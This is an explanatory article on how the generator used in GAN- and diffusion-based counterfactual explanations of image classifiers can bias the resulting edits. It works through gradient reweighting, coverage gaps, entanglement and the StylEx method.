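# Generator bias in GAN-based and diffusion-based counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

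## What a counterfactual image is and why a generator is used to make one

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a photograph edited until the classifier gives it a different, chosen label. The difference between this counterfactual image and the original is supposed to show what the classifier responds to. Researchers make such images largely to audit classifiers, and in particular to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real bearing on the class, such as the background behind a face. Most current methods make the edit with a generator, a separate model that has learned from training images what pictures look like. Generator bias is any systematic effect of the generator on the edit that does not come from the classifier.

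Suppose an age classifier labels a photograph of a man in glasses "old", but labels it "young" after the glasses are edited out. A viewer will conclude that the glasses mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced the GAN-based system StylEx, reports a similar real case. Participants watched animations of single edits for a perceived-age classifier and were asked to describe the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top-ranked edit, every participant used the word "glasses".

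The viewer's conclusion may well be right, but it could also be wrong because of entanglement, in which two features change together in an edit because they occur together in the generator's training data. For example, if glasses and wrinkles often occur together in the training photographs, the generator may smooth the skin a little whenever it removes glasses. The smoother skin alone may then have flipped the label. Asking only about the most prominent change would not reveal this.

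### The search, and what goes wrong with pixels

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, state the search for a counterfactual image in its usual form. Given a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a target class $y'$, find

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images, which the literature calls the data manifold. Keeping $d$ small ensures that the image still shows the same man, since otherwise any picture of a young person would qualify. The condition $x' \in \mathcal{M}$ is the reason for using a generator.

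Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, did more or less that. They held the classifier fixed and looked for the $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

raising $\lambda$ until the output came close enough to the target. This suits tables of data, such as the law-school records they used, where every variable means something. On images, the same procedure is a standard way of attacking a classifier. It yields adversarial examples: images changed so that the classifier errs although a person sees no relevant change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell knew this. They called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and thought that images needed more research before anyone could rely on the method there.

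*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) explains why the search ends up in such places. Even a grayscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values to vary, and the training images fill a tiny part of that space. Images of different classes also lie far apart in it. So the nearest point with another label probably lies in a region where the classifier saw no training examples and its labels are unreliable, and is not a realistic member of the other class.

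Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in semantics, roughly whether the change means anything to a person. Freiesleben answers with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. The search still returns counterfactuals for it, such as a 3 redrawn as a similar-looking 9, but no adversarial examples exist, because an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, has to be misclassified. That seems right, but it makes the distinction hard to apply in practice. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the edited image really shows, and the formula doesn't supply that. Either people have to look at the image, or a second classifier, called an oracle classifier, has to stand in for them.

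An adversarial example also shows something true about the classifier. Freiesleben reports the view of Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that these examples exploit patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people do not use. If so, a method that filters out adversarial examples makes the explanation readable partly by omitting patterns the classifier relies on.

### What the generator does

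Nobody can list or fully define the set of realistic images, so counterfactual methods use a trained image model to approximate it. The model's prior is the distribution of images it has learned.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The list of numbers gives the coordinates of a point in what is called the latent space. Small moves in latent space make small changes in the image, and some directions correspond to recognizable features, such as glasses. A variational autoencoder also has a latent space, but learns it by compressing images. Its encoder turns an image into latent coordinates, and its decoder rebuilds the image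 from them. A plain GAN has no encoder, so editing a real photograph requires an extra network or procedure to find the photograph's latent coordinates.

With a generator $G$ in hand, the search moves from pixels to latent coordinates $z$:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z} \; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda \, d\big(x, G(z)\big), \qquad x' = G(z')$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier outputs the target class. The procedure encodes the photograph, computes how a small change in $z$ would alter the classifier's output, takes a step, and repeats until the label flips. At every step the classifier receives only images that the generator can draw. If a feature occurs in real data but the generator cannot produce it, or rarely does, there is a coverage gap, and no amount of searching will put that feature into the explanation. *Explaining in Style* reports a stark one: a GAN trained on retinal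 photographs without reference to the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes.

Staying inside a generator's range does not guarantee realism either. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of search, called REVISE, to credit records, where mistakes are easier to spot than in pictures. One of the suggested records was impossible because its most recent bill (about 2,060) was higher than its largest bill over the last six months (about 1,549).

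Diffusion models work differently. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x_0$ in many steps, so that after $t$ steps the image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

with $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinking from nearly 1 toward 0 as the noise takes over. A network learns to undo the noising, and run from pure noise it produces new images. To edit a photograph, a method can add noise only part of the way, so that the layout survives and the detail is lost, and then let the network restore the detail. Left alone, the network would restore it according to its prior. Classifier guidance steers the denoising steps with the gradient of a classifier. As Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, describe it, the method replaces the direction toward likely images with the direction toward likely images of the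 target class. By Bayes' rule that direction is a sum:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y') = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y' \mid x)$$

The generator supplies $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ and the classifier supplies $\nabla_x \log p(y' \mid x)$. The finished picture shows only the accumulated total.

Many newer generators use rectified flow, which replaces the noisy path with a straight line between image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and learns the velocity along it. Zeid and Bender favor it because it makes generation deterministic and the search more stable. The roles of the generator and classifier stay the same.

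A generator only partly prevents adversarial examples. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output also has erratic local bumps among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest edit will find them. They therefore take the gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier, while the original still decides when the label has flipped. This may well help, but it adds another trained model between the classifier and the image. The problem also affects evaluation. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that its scores cannot distinguish a meaningful edit from an adversarial one that also fools other classifiers.

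### Validity, plausibility and faithfulness

A counterfactual image can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep three properties apart.

A counterfactual is valid if the edit changes the classifier's output to the target class. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple digit classifier and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. One of these, the pixel search of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, returned an image that was almost indistinguishable from the original 9 but was valid, because the classifier labeled it 7 with high probability.

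Plausibility means that the edited image looks like a real image of the target class. An unedited photograph of a dog is a fully plausible counterfactual for a photograph of a cat, but *Explaining in Style* notes that it is useless, because nearly everything differs between the two images and comparing them doesn't show which features affect the classification.

Faithfulness means that the changes shown are the ones the classifier responds to. Suppose an age classifier responds only to glasses. An edit that removes the glasses and also smooths the wrinkles is valid and may look entirely real, but it wrongly suggests that the classifier responds to wrinkles. A clumsy edit that smears out the glasses and leaves the rest alone would be a better explanation. Bender and colleagues similarly rank a low-quality image that reveals the right features above a beautiful one that does not.

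Validity can be checked by running the classifier once, and plausibility by looking at the picture, but faithfulness has no such simple test. In the digit experiment, all three edited images were valid, and the one from REVISE looked by far the most like a 7. Altmeyer and colleagues decline to call that image the most faithful because it no longer depends on the classifier alone.

Papers use the word "fidelity" for two of these properties. Altmeyer and colleagues hold that every valid counterfactual has full fidelity by construction, so they want a separate notion of faithfulness, defined as consistency with what the model has learned about the data. Bender and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean describing faithfully what the model does, with validity as only one aspect of it. A high "fidelity" score may therefore mean only that the labels flipped.

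### One black box explained with another

The central problem with generator-based methods is that they explain "one black-box model using another", as Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) write in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A change in the image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or an accident of the optimization, and the image alone does not show which.

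An early experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the classifier's influence from the generator's. In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) searched a generator's latent space for edits to CelebA celebrity photographs that would flip a hair-color classifier between black and blond. They used an oracle gender classifier to measure how often the person's apparent gender changed too. It changed in 43 percent of cases when the hair-color classifier had been trained only on black-haired men and blond women, and in 17 percent when it had been trained on all the black-haired and blond faces. Both classifiers were tested with the same generator, so the gap is decent evidence that the first one relies more on gender.

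The 17 percent is harder to interpret. Among black-haired men the figure was 45.5 percent, so changing the hair to blond also changed nearly half of the men into women. The averages in the paper imply that only about 6 percent of the blond faces were men. Both the classifier and the generator could have learned that imbalance from their training data. If the generator did, a blond man would be an improbable output. The experiment could not show how much each model contributed to the change.

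The worry that generated images may reflect the generator rather than the network being explained is older than counterfactual images. It arose in feature visualization, where researchers synthesize an image from scratch that strongly excites one unit of a network, to learn what the unit detects. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) ran that search in the latent space of a generator and got far more lifelike images than before. To test whether the images reflected the neurons or the generator's prior, they trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes plus 1,000 classes of altered images. One network's altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled, another's had swapped color channels and the third's were blurred. Using the same generator for all three networks, they found that the images synthesized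 for the altered classes were cut up, miscolored or blurred to match.

That is good evidence that a prior need not override the network. It is weaker evidence about features that don't affect a unit's activation, because the generator can set those freely. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might well add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

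*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Distill*, 2017) arranges the ways of constraining images optimized to activate a network along a spectrum. With no constraint, the search ends in adversarial examples. Stronger constraints make the images more like real inputs but increase the risk of misleading correlations. Learned priors such as GANs are near the strong end and produce the most photorealistic results, but a viewer may not be able to tell which parts of the image reflect the network and which reflect the prior. A counterfactual search starts from a given photograph and stays close to it, so the generator supplies less of the image, but the same ambiguity applies to whatever changes.

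Counterfactual methods have followed progress in image generation. xGEMs in 2018 and REVISE in 2019 searched latent spaces, REVISE mostly with variational autoencoders. Progressive Exaggeration (Singla and colleagues, 2019) morphed an image smoothly from one class toward the other, changing all the relevant attributes at once. StylEx, in 2021, split the change into separate attributes and included the classifier in the GAN's training. Diffusion methods followed from 2022, including DiME and DVCE, which differ mainly in how they give the classifier a clean enough image to classify during denoising. Most of these methods needed a generator trained for the specific dataset. Zeid and Bender drop that requirement and search the latent space of large pretrained image models, at resolutions up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. In October 2026 *CounterFlow* (2026) applied flow matching, the training method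 behind rectified flow, to the small benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *CLEAR* (2026) used a latent flow model with edits confined to regions relevant to the target class. Using pretrained models saves a great deal of computation, but the prior then comes from a vast general collection of images that may have little in common with the classifier's training data.

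## How a generator's bias becomes a wrong explanation

In a latent-space search, the classifier's gradient reaches the image only through the generator. The effect is easy to calculate in simple cases, and it can make two classifiers that have nothing in common look almost identical.

### What the generator does to the gradient

Let $x = G(z)$, and let $g$ be the classifier's gradient at $x$, which gives the sensitivity of the target-class score to each pixel. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $G$, a matrix that records how much each pixel changes when each latent coordinate changes slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to $z$ is $J^\top g$. A step of size $\eta$ moves the latent coordinates by $\eta J^\top g$ and therefore moves the image, to first order, by

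$$\Delta x \approx \eta \, J J^\top g$$

A pixel search would move the image by $\eta g$. The extra factor $JJ^\top$ comes entirely from the generator. It enlarges the gradient's components in directions where the generator's images vary a lot, shrinks them where the images vary little, and removes them where the images don't vary at all.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, derived the same factor, $JJ^\top$, using differential geometry to explain why latent searches avoid adversarial examples. They proved that for well-trained generators, $JJ^\top$ shrinks toward zero in directions leading off the data manifold, provided that the data lie in a thin enough layer around it. They illustrated this with data on a helix in three-dimensional space. Over 1,000 searches, gradient steps in the input space ended at a median distance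 of 2.34 from the helix, compared with 0.01 for steps in latent space. Bender and colleagues note that in diffusion models, passing the gradient back through the denoising steps also suppresses the part that does not align with the manifold.

This theorem supports plausibility but not faithfulness, because the same matrix also reweights the directions that stay on the manifold. The reweighting can be very uneven. On four image datasets, including digits, faces and chest X-rays, Dombrowski and colleagues found that their generators' Jacobians had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. For GANs and autoencoders, the theorem also assumes that the generator can produce all the data, which is false wherever there is a coverage gap.

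The effect is exact for a linear generator, $x = Az + \mu$, with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Here $JJ^\top = AA^\top$, which is the covariance matrix $S$ of the generated images. Suppose the classifier's score is also linear, $w \cdot x$. The smallest latent move that raises the score by 1 changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \frac{S w}{w^\top S w}$$

This is also the formula for a regression, and it gives the average difference in each feature between generated images whose scores differ by 1. The edit therefore shows what tends to accompany a higher score among the generator's images, whereas $w$ is what the classifier uses.

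### Two classifiers, almost the same edit

The following example is constructed for illustration. Feature 1 is wrinkles and feature 2 is gray hair. Each has variance 1, and their correlation in the generator's images is 0.8, so

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An age classifier that uses only wrinkles has $w = (1, 0)$, and the formula gives the edit $(1, 0.8)$. A classifier that uses only gray hair has $w = (0, 1)$ and gets the edit $(0.8, 1)$. The classifiers share no feature, yet their edits have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both edited pictures would show an older, grayer face.

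Guided diffusion also shifts the average generated image along $Sw$ if the prior is Gaussian with covariance $S$, the log-probability of the target class rises linearly along $w$, and the guidance is ideal. Starting from a partly noised photograph reduces the change in other features, because the remaining detail holds them in place. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, guidance from the wrinkles-only classifier changes gray hair 0.59 times as much as wrinkles, instead of 0.8 times. Less noise would reduce this ratio further, but would also limit how much any edit could change the image.

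The result also depends on how a method measures distance. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) criticizes the usual practice of treating latent space as flat, and proposes a geometry induced by the decoder. In the linear example, measuring the size of a move by how much the image changes would give the wrinkles-only classifier the edit $(1, 0)$, which is faithful. However, this edit ignores the correlation between wrinkles and gray hair, which helps make generated faces look real.

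### A feature that the generator never varies

Now add a third feature, a date stamp in the corner of the photograph, which the generator never varies. Its row and column in $S$ are zero. Let the classifier's weights be $(0.2, 0, 1)$, so that it relies mostly on the stamp, slightly on wrinkles and not at all on gray hair. The edit is

$$\Delta x = \frac{(0.2,\; 0.16,\; 0)}{0.04} = (5, 4, 0)$$

The score rises by 1, as required, so an edit of this size flips the classifier's decision on any image that scored less than 1 below the threshold. But the feature with the largest weight does not appear. Measuring distance in the image would not help, since it gives $(5, 0, 0)$.

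This edit contains three errors. It shows gray hair, which the classifier does not use. It omits the date stamp, which the classifier uses most. It also replaces the stamp with wrinkles, which have to change by five standard deviations to affect the classifier's output as much as one unit of date stamp would. The replacement may be the most misleading error, because it gives the viewer an explanation that seems complete and sensible even though the age classifier relies mainly on the date stamp.

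One check is to undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier. If the score stays up without the gray hair, the classifier did not need it. The table below lists weights and edits in the order wrinkles, gray hair, date stamp, and gives scores relative to the unedited image.

| Classifier's weights | Edit | Score after undoing wrinkles | Score after undoing gray hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 1 |
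| (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0, 1) | (5, 4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0, 0) | (5, 4, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The check separates the first two classifiers, whose pictures were nearly the same, and shows when a classifier doesn't use the gray hair. It doesn't help with the missing date stamp, because there is no change to undo. The classifier in the last row ignores the stamp completely, yet it gets exactly the same edit and test results as the one that relies on it. The replacement also passes the check, because the wrinkles do raise the score.

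The edit's unusual size might make an auditor suspect a missing feature but doesn't prove it, because a classifier that is merely insensitive also needs a large edit. The auditor needs information from outside the edit to find the omission, such as the experimenter's knowledge of the shortcut in tests where one was planted.

Even the first error can go undetected on real images. Undoing one change requires another edit, and if the same generator makes that edit, removing the gray hair may also smooth the wrinkles. A classifier may also respond to combinations of features. Suppose it labels a face "old" only when both wrinkles and gray hair are present, and the edit removes both. Restoring either one alone leaves the label at "young", so both features look unused even though the classifier relies on both.

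A generator that draws a feature only rarely can also produce a misleading explanation. If the date stamp had variance 1 in the generator's images and were uncorrelated with the other features, the edit would be about $(0.19, 0.15, 0.96)$, and the stamp would be by far the largest of the three changes. With variance 0.01, the edit is $(4, 3.2, 0.2)$, which makes the stamp by far the smallest change.

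### Gaps in real generators

GANs have failed to generate some kinds of objects. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used a network that assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes to compare the area each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. On bedroom scenes, the mismatch was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Better generators evidently had smaller gaps, but even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

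Bau and colleagues then took individual photographs and searched for the closest match to each that the later layers of Progressive GAN could produce. Large human figures were missing from the results, as if nobody had been in the scene. The whole generator can produce only a subset of what its later layers can, so it cannot draw anything those layers cannot. A failed search could in principle give the same result, but their procedure reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly. In a counterfactual method, this kind of loss would occur when the method encoded the photograph, before the search for a counterfactual began. The GAN that drew only healthy retinas had a similar gap.

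Diffusion models cover more of the variety in real images than GANs do, but unevenly. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 captioned photographs with images that four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) generated from the same captions. To avoid choosing features by hand, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's internal representation into a few active components out of many. They could then compare the strength of 32,000 visual concepts in the real and generated images.

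All four models suppressed concepts more often than they exaggerated them, and rare concepts were the worst affected. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wood-textured backgrounds. The deviations also differed between models. Their correlation across concepts was 0.82 between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, but only 0.41 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt. Swapping the generator could therefore change which features an explanation leaves out, even with the same classifier.

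Some of these omissions may occur because captions never describe everything in a photograph. Captions can't explain all of them, though, because white space on documents was missing even where the caption mentioned it. A more serious limitation here is that Bohacek and colleagues measured what the models tend to draw, and a classifier's gradient might still push a model to draw something it otherwise seldom draws. Their findings are closer to the date stamp with variance 0.01 than to the one with variance zero.

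*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a diffusion model trained only to coarse accuracy can still cover the data manifold at a much finer scale (roughly, its samples land near every point on it). But a model can cover every point and still give the rare ones far too little weight. According to *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier evidence shows that both GANs and diffusion models under-represent sparse regions of the data, though changes to training or sampling can reduce the problem.

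### Entanglement in real generators

Face editors often change more than the requested attribute. In *LatRef-Diff* (2026), several editors altered a person's eyeglasses when making the face older, and one also changed the apparent gender. Removing a smile changed gender in two of the editors that *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) tested. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), the baseline added what looked like makeup to a man when the requested edit was bangs. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that its own method for changing race in a diffusion model often changed the hairstyle too.

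These pictures are selected, and the first three works present the flaws of competing or baseline editors to show that their own methods do better, so the pictures are weak evidence of how often entanglement occurs. They do show that it arises even when there is no classifier to explain, so the extra changes must have come from the editors and their training.

A diffusion model's sampling settings also affect how strongly it reproduces a correlation in its training data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on deliberately skewed data, including faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They then varied only the sampling procedure, including the strength of classifier-free guidance, which steers toward a class by exaggerating the difference between the model's denoising directions with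 and without the class label. The images were less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and few sampling steps, and more skewed with strong guidance.

The number of denoising steps also affected the bias. When Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, 94.9 to 98.7 percent of the images matched the gender stereotype, depending on the number of steps. As the steps increased, image quality soon leveled off but the bias kept growing, so a developer who tuned the sampler only for quality would not notice the change in bias.

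Classifier-free guidance differs from guidance by the classifier under examination, so the numbers may not carry over to counterfactual methods. The mechanism probably does, since strong guidance of either kind favors typical members of the target class. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) relies on this tendency, training a diffusion model on biased data to produce images with the same bias, which then help to debias a classifier. However, some apparent amplification is not real. Roos and colleagues cite earlier work which found that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration of gender stereotypes came from testing it with short prompts after training it on detailed captions.

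### The same photographs fit different counterfactuals

Even a perfect generator, with no gaps and every correlation reproduced exactly, would not settle what a counterfactual image should look like. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proved this for questions such as how a given face would look if the person were older. It showed that labeled photographs almost never determine the answer, and that adding the correct causal diagram of which features influence which is still not enough.

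In one of their examples, 20 percent of young people and 40 percent of old people have gray hair, and age influences hair color. An editor ages a photograph of a young man without gray hair. How likely should gray hair be in the result?

In one possible world, chance decides hair color separately at each age, and the young man would have a 40 percent chance of being gray if he were old. In another, 20 percent of people are gray at every age, and old age turns a quarter of the remaining 80 percent gray, so 40 percent of old people are gray here too. The young man is not gray, so he is not among the 20 percent, and his chance is 25 percent. Both worlds have the same causal diagram and produce the same photographs in the same proportions, so more data would not help us choose between the two answers.

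Features without labels are even less constrained. Pan and Bareinboim describe two models that fit the same data and causal diagram. In one, ageing doesn't affect whether a person smiles, while in the other it makes every smiling person stop smiling and everyone else start.

Their practical proposal is a weaker requirement. The user chooses the features that matter, and the generator must change them at rates within the range that the data and diagram allow. Sometimes the range is a single value. If age does not affect gender in the diagram, then ageing a woman must leave her a woman, however many of the old people in the data are men. This removes the entanglement between age and gender. For the young man's gray hair, the numbers above only narrow the rate to between 25 and 50 percent.

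### When a correlated edit is the right one

Pan and Bareinboim's result limits claims about the world, where nobody can make the same man both young and old and compare. The limit doesn't apply to a classifier, because anyone can run it on the same face with and without gray hair. What would change in the world is therefore a separate question from what the classifier uses. Defenders of generator-based edits can fairly say that correlated changes are proper for the first question, since people do go gray as they age. Similarly, if a doctor wants to know how a scan would look if the patient had a disease, the image should include the changes that come with the disease, whether or not the classifier uses them.

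In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) address the first question without a classifier. They take one set of images from healthy people and another from patients, separate what the sets have in common from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. They regard a classifier's influence, including its shortcuts, as a source of error, whereas an audit looks for those shortcuts. Kelly and colleagues want an audit to expose cases where a small change unrelated to any disease flips the label to "disease", and they do not require the edited scan to be clinically plausible.

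I think the defense is correct as far as it goes, but it covers fewer edits than it might seem to.

An edit about the world should include a correlated change only if changing one feature would cause the other to change. Ageing causes gray hair, for example, but it doesn't turn women into men. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study features that don't affect each other and are correlated only through shared causes, such as how the data was collected. Changing one of these features leaves the others unchanged, so the whole correlation is confounding, which they measure as twice the mutual information between the two features. If wrinkles and gray hair were correlated only through shared causes, the correct edit for the wrinkles-only classifier would be $(1, 0)$ for both questions.

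Ordinary training does not separate causal correlations from confounded ones. *DoubleGen* (2025) gives the example of a generator trained only on smiling faces. The generator over-represents other traits that are more common among people who smile, so its images misrepresent how the population would look if everyone smiled. The paper proposes a training objective that corrects for this. Reddy and colleagues instead modify CycleGAN, a GAN that translates images between two domains, by adding losses that distinguish the feature to change from the features to keep. They warn that the task gets harder as confounding increases, which means the correction is least dependable on heavily confounded data, where it is most needed.

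Whether an edit misleads can also depend on how the viewer interprets it. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) argue that people have to interpret an explanation in the same context in which the method generated it, and that even a faithful explanation misleads if they misread it. The edit $(1, 0.8)$ accurately shows what usually accompanies a higher score but misrepresents what the classifier uses. The edit $(5, 4, 0)$ is wrong under both interpretations if date stamps vary in real photographs, because it omits the stamp. That classifier uses the stamp, so a higher score would usually come with one.

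## StylEx: edits along the latent space of a GAN

StylEx, the system from *Explaining in Style*, addresses coverage gaps by including the classifier in the generator's training, so that leaving out what the classifier responds to raises the training loss. It also splits an explanation into separate edits, such as adding glasses or whitening the hair, whereas earlier GAN methods combined all the changes in one edit.

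### Two earlier methods

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to know what makes a picture memorable. They took BigGAN, which had already learned from the ImageNet photographs, and left it unchanged. They then looked for a single direction $\theta$ in its latent space along which a step of size $\alpha$ raises the score $A$ of a memorability predictor by $\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A(G(z + \alpha\theta)) - A(G(z)) - \alpha\big)^2\Big]$$

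The same direction has to work for every picture. Moving along it generally made the object larger, rounder and more central, and the picture brighter, more colorful and less cluttered. People recognized the altered pictures more often in a memory game, so the predictor had evidently learned something real about what makes pictures memorable. But because these properties changed together, we can't tell which ones mattered to the predictor. For instance, the players' memory had no detectable relation to the measure of clutter, which may have fallen only because BigGAN generates tidier pictures when the object fills the frame.

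In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN for the classifier they wanted to explain. They divided the classifier's output range into equal steps. An encoder compresses the photograph, and the generator redraws it for whichever step the user selects, giving the user a "tuning knob" from one class to the other. One loss penalizes any difference between the requested output and the classifier's output for the redrawn image. Two more train the generator to reproduce the photograph when the user requests no change, and to recover it from an edited version.

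The classifier was already part of GAN training two years before StylEx, but the user still had only one control. *DISSECT* (2021) notes that the method finds a single path from one class to the other, and adapts it to find several.

### How StylEx trains its generator

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2. An ordinary StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into a vector $w$. Each layer applies a linear map plus a constant to $w$ to get "style" values, which control the layer's output. Together these values make up the StyleSpace, which has 3,040 coordinates for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Earlier work found that a single coordinate often controls one visible feature.

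To explain real photographs, StylEx replaces the random start with an encoder $E$. The classifier $C$, which stays fixed throughout, first produces its output $C(x)$ for the photograph $x$. The encoder compresses the photograph into $w = E(x)$. StylEx appends $C(x)$ to $w$, converts the result into style coordinates, and draws a reconstruction $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together on the sum of four losses:

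$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual GAN loss, which trains the generator to produce realistic images. The regularization loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages latent steps of equal size to change the image by similar amounts. This should even out some of the reweighting by $JJ^\top$, but it can't add a direction that the generator lacks.

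The reconstruction loss keeps $x'$ close to the photograph in three ways:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1$$

LPIPS compares two images through the internal activations of a pretrained vision network, so it tracks visual similarity better than pixel differences do.

The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and for the photograph:

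$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big] = \sum_y C_y(x') \log \frac{C_y(x')}{C_y(x)}$$

Suppose the classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of disease to an image of a diseased eye, but only 0.1 to the generator's reconstruction of it. The loss is then $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 1.76$. If the reconstruction also gets 0.9, the loss is zero.

### AttFind

After training, AttFind searches for style coordinates that affect the classifier. It starts with images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class. For every image, it moves each coordinate up and down, one at a time, regenerates the image and records the change in the class score (the logit, the output before conversion to a probability). It averages the changes over all the images and keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average. It then removes the images whose scores rose by more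 than a threshold, because this coordinate already explains them. The procedure repeats on the remaining images until none are left or it has enough coordinates.

The following numbers are invented. The target class is "old", the classifier labels all four photographs "young", and the threshold is 1.5.

| Coordinate and direction | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
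| Glasses, up | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Glasses, down | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| White hair, up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| White hair, down | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Background tint, up | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Background tint, down | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Background tint has the largest average, but AttFind discards it because the score rises in both directions. It therefore picks glasses and removes photos 1 and 2. In the next round, white hair averages 1.4 over the two remaining photos, so AttFind picks it and removes photo 3, leaving photo 4 unexplained.

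Discarding coordinates like the tint makes the results easier to read, but it can also hide a feature the classifier uses. For example, if a classifier labels a leaf "sick" whenever it is paler or darker than usual, moving the color coordinate in either direction would raise a healthy leaf's "sick" score, so AttFind would drop that coordinate.

For a single photograph, StylEx can list the coordinates that affect the score most, or keep adding coordinates until the label flips. The list for one person's perceived age differed from the list averaged over many people.

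### What happened without the classifier

*Explaining in Style* also tests a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier, in place of the StylEx generator. It measures the share of 1,000 random images whose label flips after changes to at most ten coordinates. Another baseline uses an earlier selection method by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes.

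| Classifier | Standard GAN, earlier selection method | Standard GAN, AttFind | Classifier in training, AttFind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plants | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats/dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
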